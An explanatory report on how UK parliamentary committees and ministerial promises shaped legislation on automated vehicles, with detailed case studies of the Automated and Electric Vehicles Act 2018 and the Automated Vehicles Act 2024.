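# How parliamentary committees shaped early laws on automated vehicles, drones, online safety and data protection

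## How committees examine a bill and how their influence is judged

Most new laws in the United Kingdom begin as government bills. A department decides what the law should do, specialist lawyers draft the text, and a minister must then get it through the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. Each House has a committee stage, when members go through the bill clause by clause and propose amendments.

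Between 2018 and 2025 Parliament passed six Acts on technologies that were still changing: two on automated vehicles, one on drones, one on online safety and two on data protection. Parliament could not settle every detail in advance, so the Acts leave much to delegated legislation, meaning rules that ministers make later and Parliament examines only lightly. Russell and James (2023), in *Parliamentary scrutiny*, call the growth of these powers perhaps the biggest recent concern about how Parliament examines laws. The Lords Delegated Powers Committee reports on whether a bill gives ministers too much of this power.

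Members who want to know how a minister will use a power have to ask while they are still considering the bill. The minister often answers with a ministerial commitment, which is a promise of future action made in debate or in a letter to members. If the Act does not contain the promise, it is a soft commitment, and no statute requires anyone to keep it. Much of what a committee achieves can therefore be in what ministers promised and then did, rather than in the text of the Act.

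### From draft to Act

In pre-legislative scrutiny, the government publishes a draft bill and a committee examines it before the bill formally enters Parliament. The government decides whether to publish a draft, and it rarely does. The Bennett School (2022) counted eight parliamentary committee reports since 1997 that called for the practice to become a key part of lawmaking.

First reading, the formal introduction, involves no debate. At second reading the House debates the principle of the bill, and a defeat ends it. No one can change the wording until after second reading. In the Commons, MPs then usually vote to send the bill to a public bill committee and fix the date by which it must finish. The committee is temporary and has about twenty members, according to *Mapping Mutations in Legislation* (Dixon and Jones, 2018). Its membership reflects party strength in the House, so a government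 with a Commons majority also has a majority on the committee. The committee normally starts by questioning outside witnesses or officials in evidence sessions, then works through the clauses.

In the Lords, by contrast, any peer may attend committee stage, table amendments and speak, and the government cannot impose a timetable. Some bills go to a grand committee, which sits away from the main chamber and holds no votes. A single objection blocks an amendment there, so a peer who meets opposition withdraws the amendment and leaves the matter for a later stage. The Lords also hears no witnesses at committee stage. *The Legislative Process*, a report by the Lords Constitution Committee, contrasts this with the Commons, which usually holds evidence sessions.

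At report stage the whole House considers further changes, and ministers often table the amendments they promised in committee. At third reading, the next stage, the Commons cannot amend a bill but the Lords can, partly so that ministers can fulfil earlier undertakings.

The bill then goes through the same stages in the other House. If the second House changes the text, the two exchange amendments until they agree, a process called ping-pong. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the handbook for civil servants who run bills, warns departments to have concessions ready. If one House insists on an amendment that the other has rejected, and the other rejects it again without offering anything new, the bill normally dies. The Commons can eventually override the Lords under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, but only on bills that started in the Commons.

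Where a bill starts also determines whether MPs question witnesses about it. When a bill arrives from the Lords, the Commons committee by convention goes straight to the clauses, though no rule forbids witnesses. According to the UK Parliament's *Public bill committees* page, Standing Order 84A allows a committee on a timetabled bill to send for people and papers and hear oral evidence. The Cabinet Office records the convention without giving a reason for it. Because the Lords took no evidence when it had the bill and the Commons takes only written evidence, a bill can become law without any committee having questioned an expert on its final text.

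Four of the six Acts fell under this convention. The Data Protection Act 2018, the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 (marked HL in the UK Parliament's *Government Bill* list), the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 all started in the Lords. The other two, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 and the Online Safety Act 2023, started in the Commons, where evidence sessions are normal.

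### How a probing amendment works

Committees debate a bill through amendments, so a member who wants an explanation tables a change to the bill, often one that nobody expects to pass. This is called a probing amendment. In *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, by Russell, Gover and colleagues, opposition spokespeople spoke openly about the practice, and one described amendments "never intended to appear on the face of the bill".

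Suppose a clause lets a minister set safety rules for drones, and an MP wants to know whether the minister will consult airline pilots first. At least three sitting days before the committee could reach the clause, the MP tables an amendment that would require the minister to consult them. Civil servants write the minister a note on what the amendment would do, what the MP probably wants, and whether to resist it, accept it, accept it in principle or agree to consider it. In committee the MP moves the amendment and explains the concern. The minister rejects the wording, perhaps as too rigid, but gives an assurance that the department will consult pilots anyway. The MP then withdraws the amendment without a vote. The clause stays the same, and the assurance is recorded in Hansard, the official record of debates.

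The Cabinet Office tells the bill team (the civil servants responsible for the bill) to keep a daily list of the minister's commitments in committee and start work on them at once. If the minister agrees to write to a member, the letter should go within 24 hours if possible, with copies to the rest of the committee. If the minister promises to think again, the committee's clerk notes it, and amendments on the subject are then likely to be debated at report stage.

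Ministers can promise guidance or a consultation more easily than an amendment. A promise to amend the bill needs advance clearance from the Cabinet committee that manages the government's legislation. A promise of guidance or a consultation does not, although the relevant policy committee must agree if the promise would change policy. Many members willingly accept these assurances. Russell and colleagues found that the government's own backbenchers often wanted guidance, funding or a clear statement in Hansard, and that they sometimes negotiated the minister's exact words beforehand.

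An amendment withdrawn in committee sometimes later becomes law in another form. *Incorrect assumptions about bill committees can damage perceptions* (Thompson, 2016) describes the case of Andrew Rosindell, a Conservative MP on the committee for the Crime and Security Bill of 2009–10. The bill banned prisoners from having mobile phones, and Rosindell asked why it left out other communication devices. The minister did not accept his amendment but agreed to think about it, so the committee's formal record shows only a failed amendment. At report stage, the minister moved his own amendment to replace "mobile telephones" with "electronic communications devices".

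### A minister's words in court

Since the early 1990s, courts have sometimes used what ministers told Parliament, which can make a promise in Hansard look more binding than it is. The case behind this, Pepper v Hart, concerned income tax on school places provided as a benefit in kind. According to ACCA's *Pepper v Hart* summary, the tax authority wanted to value each place at the school's average cost per pupil, and the taxpayer at the much smaller extra cost of one more child. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found for the taxpayer. It decided the case by a majority on 26 November 1992, according to the Attorney General's answer in Hansard (1993).

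They allowed courts to consult parliamentary material on three conditions. The legislation must be ambiguous or obscure, or lead to an absurdity. The material must consist of a statement by a minister or another promoter of the bill, with whatever else is needed to understand it. The statement must be clear. A court applied the last condition in a planning case reported in the Estates Gazette, about whether a time limit on enforcement protected homes made by subdividing a building. It refused to use Hansard because the minister's words were not clear enough.

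The rule helps a court decide what the words of an Act mean. If a minister explains that "operator" in clause 4 covers a person who flies a drone remotely, a judge may be able to use that statement. A promise to publish guidance by the summer does not clarify any ambiguous provision in the bill. For such promises, the Cabinet Office relies on politics, saying that "Parliament will hold ministers to any commitments they make on the floor". A few legislatures have standing bodies that check on promises afterwards.

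Where the minister spoke also matters. In 1997 a minister told the Commons that Pepper v Hart did not extend to correspondence or other statements outside Parliament (Hansard, 1997). The Cabinet Office now takes a slightly different view, that a minister's letter to a public bill committee may count as evidence and, once published, may come under the rule. The courts are also unlikely to take account of a minister's correction made after the House has passed the bill.

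### What researchers have measured

The Commons approved evidence sessions in November 2006, when it turned its old standing committees into public bill committees. Levy (2009), in *Strengthening parliament's powers of scrutiny*, made the first comprehensive study of the change. She held almost 30 interviews with government and opposition spokespeople, backbenchers, clerks and witnesses, and examined the documents of every such committee in the 2006–07 and 2007–08 sessions. She found many benefits and recommended further improvements. Because she studied the committees while everyone was still learning how to use them, and much of her study rests on the views of people who took part, it is better evidence of how members used witnesses than of how far bills changed.

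Thompson's *written evidence (LEG0058)* to a parliamentary inquiry traces how a witness's suggestion changed one bill from those sessions, the Health and Social Care Bill. On 8 January 2008 the Liberal Democrat MP Sandra Gidley asked the witness, Lady Justice Smith, whether she would change anything else in the bill. The judge pointed to the panels that would rule on whether health professionals were fit to practise. The bill required certain panel members to be "professionally qualified", and she thought it should say "legally qualified". No MP had raised the point at second reading. The opposition tabled an amendment, which the minister accepted was worthwhile and promised to redraft. The House passed his version at report stage on 18 February, and the minister told MPs that it was a good example of what evidence-taking added.

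Thompson found that in committees from 2007 to 2010, MPs attributed an amendment to oral evidence over 100 times and used evidence to support an argument 454 times. In committees that took evidence, MPs and ministers each tabled about 50 per cent more amendments, though the MPs' amendments succeeded no more often. Thompson takes the extra ministerial amendments as a sign that evidence prompts governments to fix their bills earlier. That is plausible, but the bills themselves may have differed. Witnesses normally appear on bills that start in the Commons, and the Cabinet Office notes that most flagship measures start there.

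Thompson also criticises how witnesses are chosen and how little time MPs have to use their evidence. The selection process is opaque and largely controlled by the government, and MPs complain of hearing from "the usual suspects". If the last witness appears on a Tuesday, the committee can start on the clauses that Thursday, but the Cabinet Office's rule of thumb is that amendments for a Thursday sitting must be submitted before the House rises on Monday. An MP who learns something from the final witness has therefore missed the usual deadline for amending the opening clauses, and must hope the chair accepts a late amendment or wait for report stage.

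Committees seem to change bills more than the number of accepted amendments suggests. Thompson found that, of over 17,000 amendments that backbench MPs moved in committee between 2000 and 2010, ministers accepted 88, some of which only corrected spelling. But when she followed the bills to report stage, she found over 1,400 changes that ministers linked to the committee's work. She added 193 changes that ministers made just before or during committee in response to members, and over 125 to regulations and codes of conduct, which brings the total above 1,700. (In her evidence to Parliament, she dated the 1,400 changes to 2000–2012 and put the rate at about ten a bill, compared with the three that J. A. G. Griffith reported in the 1970s.) The figure depends on ministers' own attributions, and a minister can easily credit a committee, so it may include some changes that the government would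 have made anyway.

Meg Russell and Daniel Gover attacked the same problem by tracing each idea through both Houses. Their book is the most detailed study of the process for over 40 years, as Russell and Gover (2017), in *Legislation at Westminster*, a summary of it, describe. The article by Russell and colleagues uses the same material: all 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012. Ministers proposed 886 of them and got 839 through, or 95 per cent. Everyone else proposed 3,475 and got 125 through, of which later votes overturned 99. That leaves 26, about 0.7 per cent. (The article prints "below 0.01%", which is an arithmetic slip.)

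The researchers then linked every amendment to others with a similar effect at earlier and later stages, so that an opposition proposal in committee and the minister's version at report counted as one "strand". The 4,361 amendments became 2,050 strands. Of the 1,864 that began outside government, 294 (about 16 per cent) ended in some change of policy. On the Public Bodies Bill, the government dropped a schedule listing 150 bodies that it might abolish, and this one concession accounted for 70 of the 294. Without those 70 strands, the rate is about one in eight, still far above 0.7 per cent.

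A count of successful amendments can both understate and overstate parliamentary influence. It understates members' influence because ministers redraft members' ideas and table them under their own names, because a probing amendment achieves its purpose if it gets a useful answer, and because promises of guidance are not counted. It can also overstate Parliament's influence. A Lords defeat of the government counts as a success until the Commons reverses it, and a large number of government amendments may contain little of substance. Russell and colleagues judged that 69 per cent of the government amendments in their sample had little or no policy content. Of the remainder, 60 per cent followed pressure from members outside government.

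Counting altered text does not show who asked for a change either, though the method is quick and anyone can repeat it. Dixon and Jones used software to compare successive versions of bills from three parliamentary sessions, and measured the share of lines added or removed at each stage. They found that bills grew and changed considerably.

Ministers drop or soften ideas before a bill appears because they expect trouble in Parliament. Political scientists call this anticipated reactions, and no count of influence captures it. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Russell described it as "probably the most important and the least measurable" of Parliament's effects. Departments set out these expectations in handling strategies, which a Cabinet committee must approve before a bill is introduced.

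### Following a promise to its result

For each of the six Acts, this report first identifies the witness, amendment or committee report that raised a point, and the date. It then quotes the minister's promise exactly. The verb matters because ministers need clearance to say that they will bring forward an amendment, but not to say that they will "consider" a matter. Next, the report finds the later document that shows the result, which may be a government amendment, regulations, a code of practice or a published review. Comparing the promise with that document gives one of six outcome labels.

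| Outcome label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The government did what the minister promised, by the date given if there was one |
| Kept late | The government did it after that date |
| Kept in altered form | The government acted on the point, but differently from what the minister described |
| Not kept | The time for action passed and nothing came, or the government did the opposite |
| Lapsed | An event such as an election or the loss of the bill removed the promise before it fell due |
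| Not yet due | The time for action has not arrived |

A label shows only whether the government kept its word, so each case also needs a check on whether the change would have happened without the committee. If a consultation paper had already announced the policy, the promise in committee probably added little beyond a public record. The case for influence is stronger if nobody in government had mentioned the idea before a witness or member raised it, as with "legally qualified", or if ministers faced likely defeat. Russell and colleagues found that in 2005–10, proposals with cross-party support led to change 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those from a single party.

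Even when a concession closely follows a debate, the debate may not have caused it. The Cabinet Office advises ministers to seek clearance before ping-pong for the concessions they are almost certain to need, and contingent clearance for others to use only if pressed. Ministers may therefore have agreed the concession among themselves weeks earlier. If they did so because they expected the debate, members did influence the law, but a reader cannot tell this from Hansard alone.

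## The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 decides who pays when a car that is driving itself injures someone. British motor insurance traditionally covers a driver's mistakes. When software is driving, there may be no driver at fault, and an injured person might have to sue a manufacturer. Part 1 of the Act makes the car's insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was to blame. It applies only to vehicles on a list that the Transport Secretary has to keep. (Part 2 deals with charging points for electric cars.)

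Insurers helped to design this rule before MPs saw it. Ben Howarth of the Association of British Insurers explained their reasoning to a Commons committee on 14 March 2017 (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witnesses*, 2017). The government had asked whether motor policies should cover product liability, a manufacturer's responsibility for faulty goods. Insurers first assumed they would do this but decided against it, partly because product liability lasts only ten years. They preferred to pay the victim under the motor policy and pursue the manufacturer themselves. If the maker of an old car can no longer be sued, the insurer bears the loss instead of the victim.

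### One accident, section by section

Suppose Anna's car is driving itself along a motorway while she reads. It fails to recognise a stopped van ahead and hits it. Anna and the van's driver, Tom, are both hurt, and Tom's injuries are worth £80,000 in compensation.

If Anna's model is not on the section 1 list, Part 1 does not apply and Tom must rely on the ordinary law. If it is, section 2 makes her insurer liable to both Tom and Anna, because the car was insured and was driving itself when it caused the accident. Neither of them has to prove that the software was defective. In Hansard's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill (First sitting)* (2017), David Williams of the insurer AXA gave MPs the starker example of an automated car that works perfectly but skids on black ice and hits a bus queue. The insurer pays and probably recovers nothing from the manufacturer.

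Under section 3, Tom receives less if his own carelessness contributed to the crash. Anna receives nothing if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate, for example if she used a motorway system on a country lane. Tom could still claim in that case.

Under section 4, if Anna knew about a vital software update, did not install it, and the crash was a direct result, her policy may exclude her own claim. Tom still gets his £80,000, but the insurer can recover it from Anna as far as the policy allows. Once the insurer has settled with Tom, section 5 lets it claim against anyone else responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer.

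### Two bills and one minister

The government first put this scheme into the Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill. A public bill committee heard witnesses on 14 March 2017 and began examining the clauses two days later, but the bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the June election. On 18 October ministers introduced a replacement, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill. A new committee sat on four days between 31 October and 16 November, according to the table of stages in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018). John Hayes, a transport minister, took both bills through committee and faced many of the same questions each time.

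The election also gave his department seven months to redraft the bill. Any influence the first committee had would appear in the wording of the new bill as introduced, so counting successful amendments would miss it.

### From "operating system" to "software"

Clause 4 of the March bill let insurers limit their liability when someone had altered the car's "operating system" or failed to install updates to it. At the evidence session on 14 March, Steve Baker, a Conservative MP and former software engineer, asked whether "operating system" was the right term. In a car, firmware starts up the devices, the operating system makes them usable by other programs, and application software on top would probably do the driving. An owner who tampered with the driving program might not have touched the operating system, and a court might decide that clause 4 did not apply. Howarth replied that his association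 had not looked at the wording in much detail but would support clearer words if they were needed.

On 16 March, Baker moved amendments to replace "operating system" with "software", which he defined with the help of a computing dictionary (Hansard, *Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill (Fourth sitting)*, 2017). Hayes would not accept the amendments that day, but when Baker asked him to consider the issue further, he answered "I commit to doing so". Baker then withdrew the amendments.

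In the same debate, Labour wanted regulations to stop cars from driving themselves unless their software was up to date. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative, objected that some updates are critical and others just nice to have, such as one that makes a car take a bend more comfortably. Baker agreed that only safety-critical updates should matter. Rob Marris, a Labour MP and former personal injury lawyer, pointed out that parts of the clause applied only if a person "knows" that the policy requires an update, which would let people plead ignorance. He asked for "knows or should have known". Hayes said he would look at it.

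All three points had found their way into the law by the time the Act passed.

| | March 2017 bill | October 2017 bill | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | The vehicle's operating system | The vehicle's software | As in October |
| Updates that count | Those the policy requires | Those that are "safety-critical", meaning that the car is unsafe without them | As in October |
| What the insured person must know | In some subsections, that the policy requires the update | That the update is safety-critical, or they "ought reasonably to know" it | As in October |

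Hayes's promise to consider the wording was kept, even though the bill it concerned never became law. The evidence session explains only a little of the change. Baker had already raised "operating system" at second reading, before any witness appeared, and he told the committee on 16 March that it had taken no expert evidence on the point. Howarth removed a possible objection by showing that insurers would not defend the old wording, but he did not propose a replacement. He used the phrase "safety-critical upgrades" on 14 March, in answer to a question from Marris about cost, but the argument for limiting the clause to such updates came from MPs two days later.

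The government may also have needed little persuading. Its explanatory notes to the March bill already described clause 4 as covering a vehicle's "software or operating system", so Baker had found a gap between the policy and the drafting. Finding such a gap is useful committee work, but a smaller achievement than changing a minister's mind.

### Who should install the update

Marris's change drew a new complaint on 31 October, when Iain Stewart, a Conservative on both committees, told witnesses that "ought reasonably to know" was "very woolly". He gave the example of a driver who gets an email about an update while rushing out at nine in the morning and decides to install it that evening. Williams thought the bill allowed a reasonable delay, though he would have preferred a car with a fatal flaw not to move until the owner updated it. Howarth said the duty to carry out updates should "definitely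 be on the manufacturer", but that insurers still needed protection from people who deliberately got round the system.

When the second committee reached clause 4 on 14 November, Craig Tracey, the Conservative chair of an all-party group on insurance, took up that argument. In Hansard's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill (First sitting)* (2017), he predicted that disputes over what an owner should have known, and over whether a missing update had caused a crash, would slow payments to claimants. He wanted the law to make manufacturers responsible in every case. They could build cars that would not start, or would not drive themselves, until the update was installed. Alan Brown of the Scottish National Party proposed a milder version, under which owners would be liable only if the manufacturer had made all reasonable efforts to notify them and arrange the installation. Its wording was almost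 identical to that of a Labour amendment from March.

Hayes gave the standard reply that international standards were still developing and Britain should not act alone. He expected most updates to arrive automatically over the air. He then departed from his brief and said he was "not entirely convinced" by the advice he had received. He said he would reflect and come back to Tracey "if there is more to be said".

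A promise worded that way would be hard to break. The Act places no duty on manufacturers, and the test in section 4 still depends on what the insured person knew or ought to have known. Hayes was firmer about the wider safety rules, saying in the same debate that "robust standards will be in place before the vehicles arrive to market". That commitment falls due only when listed vehicles go on sale, which has not yet happened.

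Hayes had said that the clause aimed to protect insurers from negligent owners. An opposition MP corrected him for the record, saying he thought it was there to protect consumers unless they wilfully refused an update. The MP warned that the minister's words could later be used to interpret the law, evidently with the Pepper v Hart rule in mind. Hayes answered that the two of them were not far apart, a reply that would give a court little help in interpreting the clause.

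### The promise to consult on the list

The witnesses repeatedly relied on the ministers' list of vehicles to settle difficult questions. Iwan Parry of the Transport Research Laboratory suggested that a vehicle might have to record certain data about accidents to qualify for the list. Howarth said that the list would solve many of the bill's potential problems. Williams conceded that the bill had no robust framework for storing and sharing data, but he preferred having the bill soon to waiting for a framework, and he worried that manufacturers might delay an amendment for two years. The insurers were not pressing for amendments, so much depended on how ministers would decide which cars to list.

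MPs had seen this in March, when Andy McDonald, Labour's transport spokesman, proposed requiring the Transport Secretary to consult on the criteria for listing, publish them, and consult again before changing them. According to Street Guide's *Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill (Third sitting)* (2017), a copy of the official debate, Hayes thought this unnecessary. He said the list was an administrative matter, and a vehicle that met the definition had to go on it. But he promised continued consultation, and said the government would publish the standards for automated vehicles as they developed, when appropriate. McDonald remarked that the minister had seemed to be speaking in support of the amendment, and withdrew it.

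Richard Fuller, a Conservative, had a different worry about the definition. The March bill described a car able to drive itself "without having to be monitored by an individual", and he feared that the word "monitored" would shift risk on to drivers. He preferred "controlled". Hayes said he might write to the committee about it.

The text quoted in SCL's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill* (2017) shows that the phrase about monitoring had gone from clause 1 by October. The Act defines a vehicle as "driving itself" when it is "not being controlled, and does not need to be monitored ...". Fuller's question may not have prompted the removal, since the March bill already defined "driving itself" in clause 7. Clause 1 also gained a condition that people may lawfully use the vehicle while it drives itself.

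Karl Turner, who led for Labour on the second bill, called the new wording "just semantic". On 2 November he told the committee that, according to Hansard, Hayes had promised the first committee to amend the bill and tighten the definition, and that nothing had happened in six months (Parallel Parliament, 2017). Turner overstated the promise, since Hayes had agreed in the March debate on clause 1 to consult, publish and reflect, and had called further amendment superfluous. Hayes also overstated what had changed when he told Howarth on 31 October that the government had since agreed to define a list of automated vehicles, because the March bill already required one.

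Turner moved McDonald's amendment again, with only small changes of wording. Clive Efford, also Labour, added a probing amendment and a new clause that went much further. Ministers would have had to set up a system for approving the software itself, with an appeal process for manufacturers. The criteria would have included how the car handed control to and from a person, and how it dealt with "moral judgements" when it had to choose between two collisions.

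Oliver Letwin, a Conservative and former cabinet minister, thought Efford had found a flaw. Clause 1 allowed the Transport Secretary to ask only whether a car drove "safely". Letwin imagined a car that was technically excellent but would choose to hit a group of small children rather than a very old man. He feared that officials would tell a future minister that refusing to list the car was unlawful, because the Act dealt with safety and did not mention ethics. He wanted the law to let ministers consider ethics without forcing them to.

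Hayes replied that, on the advice he had received, only vehicles considered "safe and ethical" would reach the market. When Letwin pressed him, he said he wanted to reflect before making this his definitive position. Parliament did not change the word "safely", and Hayes's remark would probably not help a court interpret it, because he had asked for time to think and so had not made a clear statement.

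Hayes told Turner that consultation was "an implicit part" of the process and asked him to withdraw the amendment. Turner said the debate had persuaded him that the bill needed something explicit, and forced a vote. The committee rejected the amendment by nine votes to six, according to Street Guide's *Parliamentary Debate*. Nine of the committee's 17 members were Conservatives, so Letwin appears to have voted with the government despite his criticisms.

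The Lords did not reverse the result. The Delegated Powers Committee reported on the bill, and UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* lists a letter about that report from the Lords minister, Baroness Sugg, dated 29 May 2018. Peers sent back 32 amendments, which the Commons accepted on 26 June. Jesse Norman was by then the minister in charge of the bill, according to Street Guide's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill* (2018). Section 1 of the Act requires the Transport Secretary to publish the list and keep it up to date. It does not require the Transport Secretary to consult on the criteria or publish them, and because the list is not delegated legislation, neither House votes on what goes into it.

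### What happened to the list

In 2020 the government asked for evidence on automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on a motorway, and on whether cars that had them should count as automated under the Act. Its response explained how it would list and register such vehicles. With the response came a *Sample list of automated vehicles (AVs) for use in Great Britain*, which includes an example decision from October 2021 on an imaginary model made by "Manufacturer A".

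The government therefore kept Hayes's promise of consultation, which had no deadline, in the sense that it asked for outside views before it listed any vehicles. But ministers chose to consult on one motorway system, whereas Turner's amendment would have required them to consult on the general criteria and on every later change to them. The committee probably did not cause even this limited consultation. Howarth told MPs on 31 October that he already expected a detailed consultation, and Greg Knight, a Conservative, had said in March that any good Transport Secretary would hold one.

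Part 1 came into force on 21 April 2021, almost three years after the Act became law. Five years later, the list was still not in use. In *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain*, as it stood in May 2026, the government wrote that the Transport Secretary "will publish" a list, which suggests that no vehicle was yet on it. If so, no insurer had paid a claim under section 2, and no court had considered what "safely" means or when a driver ought to know about an update. Section 7 requires a report to Parliament on how the list is working, but only within two years of its first publication, so the report is not yet due.

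In 2017 Hayes defended the section 1 list as a way of telling insurers which cars needed a new kind of policy. The list has since gained a use that neither committee discussed. In 2026 the government opened a scheme for companies to pilot self-driving vehicles without a safety driver, and a vehicle must be on the list to join, according to the law firm summary in Mondaq's *Self-driving vehicles take to the road*. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* distinguishes the scheme from earlier trials, which need a safety driver who is ready to take over.

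That makes the 2017 arguments more important now. A vague test of "safely" would do limited harm if the list only sorted cars for insurance. But because a vehicle must be listed before it can use the roads, it matters a good deal whether ministers can refuse it for reasons other than technical safety, and whether anyone outside government can see the criteria.

Other controls partly make up for this. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles government launches self driving pilot scheme*, officials will assess the driving system against a draft United Nations regulation with minimum technical standards, much as Hayes had said that international rules would eventually supply the criteria. Vehicles that cannot meet construction rules written for human drivers also need a special order, and passenger services can apply for a separate permit under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The 2024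 Act also has its own procedure for authorising self-driving vehicles. According to a 2025 consultation paper published by UK Parliament, this procedure was not yet in force, and vehicles listed under the 2018 Act would meanwhile count as authorised under the new offences on misleading marketing.

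## The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The 2018 Act makes an insurer pay when a self-driving car injures someone, but it left the person in the driving seat legally responsible for how the car drove. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law that May, moves this responsibility to a company. It also creates a procedure for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves, the hardest part of which is settling how safe a vehicle has to be. The government had chosen a safety standard before the bill reached Parliament, and peers persuaded it to put that standard in the Act.

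### Who answers for the driving

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in Leeds must first ask the Transport Secretary to authorise the vehicle model, which has to pass the self-driving test in section 1. The vehicle must be designed or adapted so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, and that feature must be able to do this "safely and legally". The Act defines "safely" as to an "acceptably safe" standard, and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

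A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, becomes the authorised self-driving entity. It is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must give regulators safety data, and its managers face criminal penalties if it fails to provide the data. Ministers can fine it, order changes or quickly suspend the authorisation. A driverless taxi would have nobody on board who could take the wheel, so a licensed operator would also have to oversee the fleet and deal with breakdowns. In a car that drives itself for only part of a journey, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". This person is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car signals them to, and the signal must leave enough time to prepare.

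The company is also responsible for safety-critical software updates. Lord Davies of Gower, the Conservative minister who took the bill through the Lords, confirmed this on 10 January 2024, according to *All 12 contributions to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Ministerial Extracts Only)*, a copy of the debates on the website Parallel Parliament. He added that rules could require a car to check for the latest update before it drove itself. Craig Tracey had asked for almost exactly this in the 2017 committee but did not get it.

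The phrase "acceptably safe" does not specify a level of safety, so section 2 requires the Transport Secretary to write a statement of safety principles. Section 1 requires the Transport Secretary to have "particular regard" to the statement when applying the self-driving test, so anyone who wants to influence how safe the vehicles must be has to influence the statement. Under section 38, the Transport Secretary must also report each year on how far the vehicles on the road meet the principles.

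### Evidence at second hand

The bill started in the Lords, so by convention no committee questioned witnesses on it. The Commons public bill committee met on 19 March 2024 and had reached the last new clauses by 3:30 that afternoon.

Experts had given their views earlier, to the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that review the law and recommend reforms. Their joint review took four years. Lord Tunnicliffe, a Labour spokesman, told peers that it had included three rounds of consultation between November 2018 and March 2021, with 350 meetings and over 400 written responses. In Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Debate* (2023), which collects his speeches, he complained that after all this work the commissions had still not picked a safety standard. They had offered three:

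- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The commissions called the choice "essentially a political question, best taken by ministers", and recommended that the law require ministers to publish a standard. In August 2022 the government proposed the "competent and careful" driver as the standard. According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026), 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against.

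In the debates, members also cited other evidence they had read. Baroness Randerson, a Liberal Democrat, cited the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, which had told the Commons Transport Committee that the public would expect much more than an improvement on average. She also read out the committee's warning that people who rarely drive will lose the skill they need to take over in an emergency. Peers used a briefing from the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, and MPs passed on points from Guide Dogs and the TUC. These groups could influence what members asked, but members could not ask them whether particular wording would work.

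### How "careful and competent" got into the Act

The bill as introduced did not mention careful or competent drivers. Clause 2 required only that ministers frame the principles with a view to making road safety in Great Britain better than it would otherwise be. At second reading, on 28 November 2023, Lord Davies said the government intended to draft the principles in line with its "safety ambition" that vehicles should match a careful and competent human driver. Because the bill did not include this ambition, a later minister could have dropped it without amending the Act.

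Three peers tabled stricter wording. The House of Lords' *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]* (2023) lists an amendment by Lord Hampton, a crossbencher, to put "a high standard of safety" in clause 1. Another House of Lords list shows that Lord Liddle, Tunnicliffe's fellow Labour spokesman, proposed replacing "acceptably safe standard" in the same clause with the level of a careful and competent driver. Tunnicliffe also referred to a careful and competent driver in his amendment to clause 2, but he asked for a stricter standard than the government's own ambition.

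| Version | What it required |
|---|---|
| Bill as introduced | Road safety better than it would otherwise be |
| Hampton | A "high standard of safety", and road safety "significantly better for all road users" |
| Liddle | Safety equivalent to a careful and competent human driver |
| Tunnicliffe | Road safety better than if careful and competent humans were driving the same vehicles |
| Government, February 2024 | Safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and road safety better than it would otherwise be |

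When peers debated these on 10 January 2024, Tunnicliffe argued that the bill had in effect chosen the average driver as its standard, and that the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified. He said a company spending heavily on software would look for the hard minimum, which in clause 2 was only a small improvement. He also proposed a "toddler test" for when an automated vehicle first kills a small child and somebody has to explain the death to the mother. Tunnicliffe, who had once run a railway that killed two or three people a year, thought the only defensible answer was that a careful and competent driver would have hit the child too.

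Davies replied that the government's standard was the highest of the three. Tunnicliffe interrupted to say that he was wrong, and the two agreed to sort it out later. Davies was describing the ambition, which used the highest standard, while Tunnicliffe was describing the bill, which did not contain that standard.

The minister then refused to put the phrase in the bill. He said the commissions had established that the right level of safety depends on what risk the public will accept, so the standard belonged in guidance that ministers could revise after consultation. He also correctly noted that Tunnicliffe's wording went beyond the ambition. The same day he turned down two related requests. Tunnicliffe wanted both Houses to approve the statement before it took effect, but Davies preferred the weaker procedure used for the Highway Code, under which a document takes effect unless a House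 objects. Liddle wanted the bill to list whom ministers must consult, but Davies said the list would soon be out of date.

Twenty days later the government tabled amendments on all three points, and Davies moved them at report stage on 6 February. Amendment 3 put the careful and competent driver into clause 2. Amendment 6 required ministers to consult organisations representing the industry, road users and road safety. Under Amendment 7, in the House of Lords' *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]*, the first statement takes effect only if both Houses vote for it, while later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. Davies still thought guidance was the best place for the standard, but he had "reflected on our discussions in recent weeks" and accepted that Parliament should set its limits (Parallel Parliament). Tunnicliffe urged Labour peers to support the minister's amendments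 over more demanding ones from their colleague Lord Berkeley. He reasoned that anything in the government's name would become law because it had a majority in the Commons.

The committee took a policy that was already 17 months old and turned it into a legal minimum that no minister can lower without a new Act. It also gained a vote on the document that applies it. There is good evidence that peers caused these changes, since the minister had refused each point in January and later gave that month's debates as his reason for changing position. The government was also short of votes, winning the only division at report stage, on a different amendment, by four.

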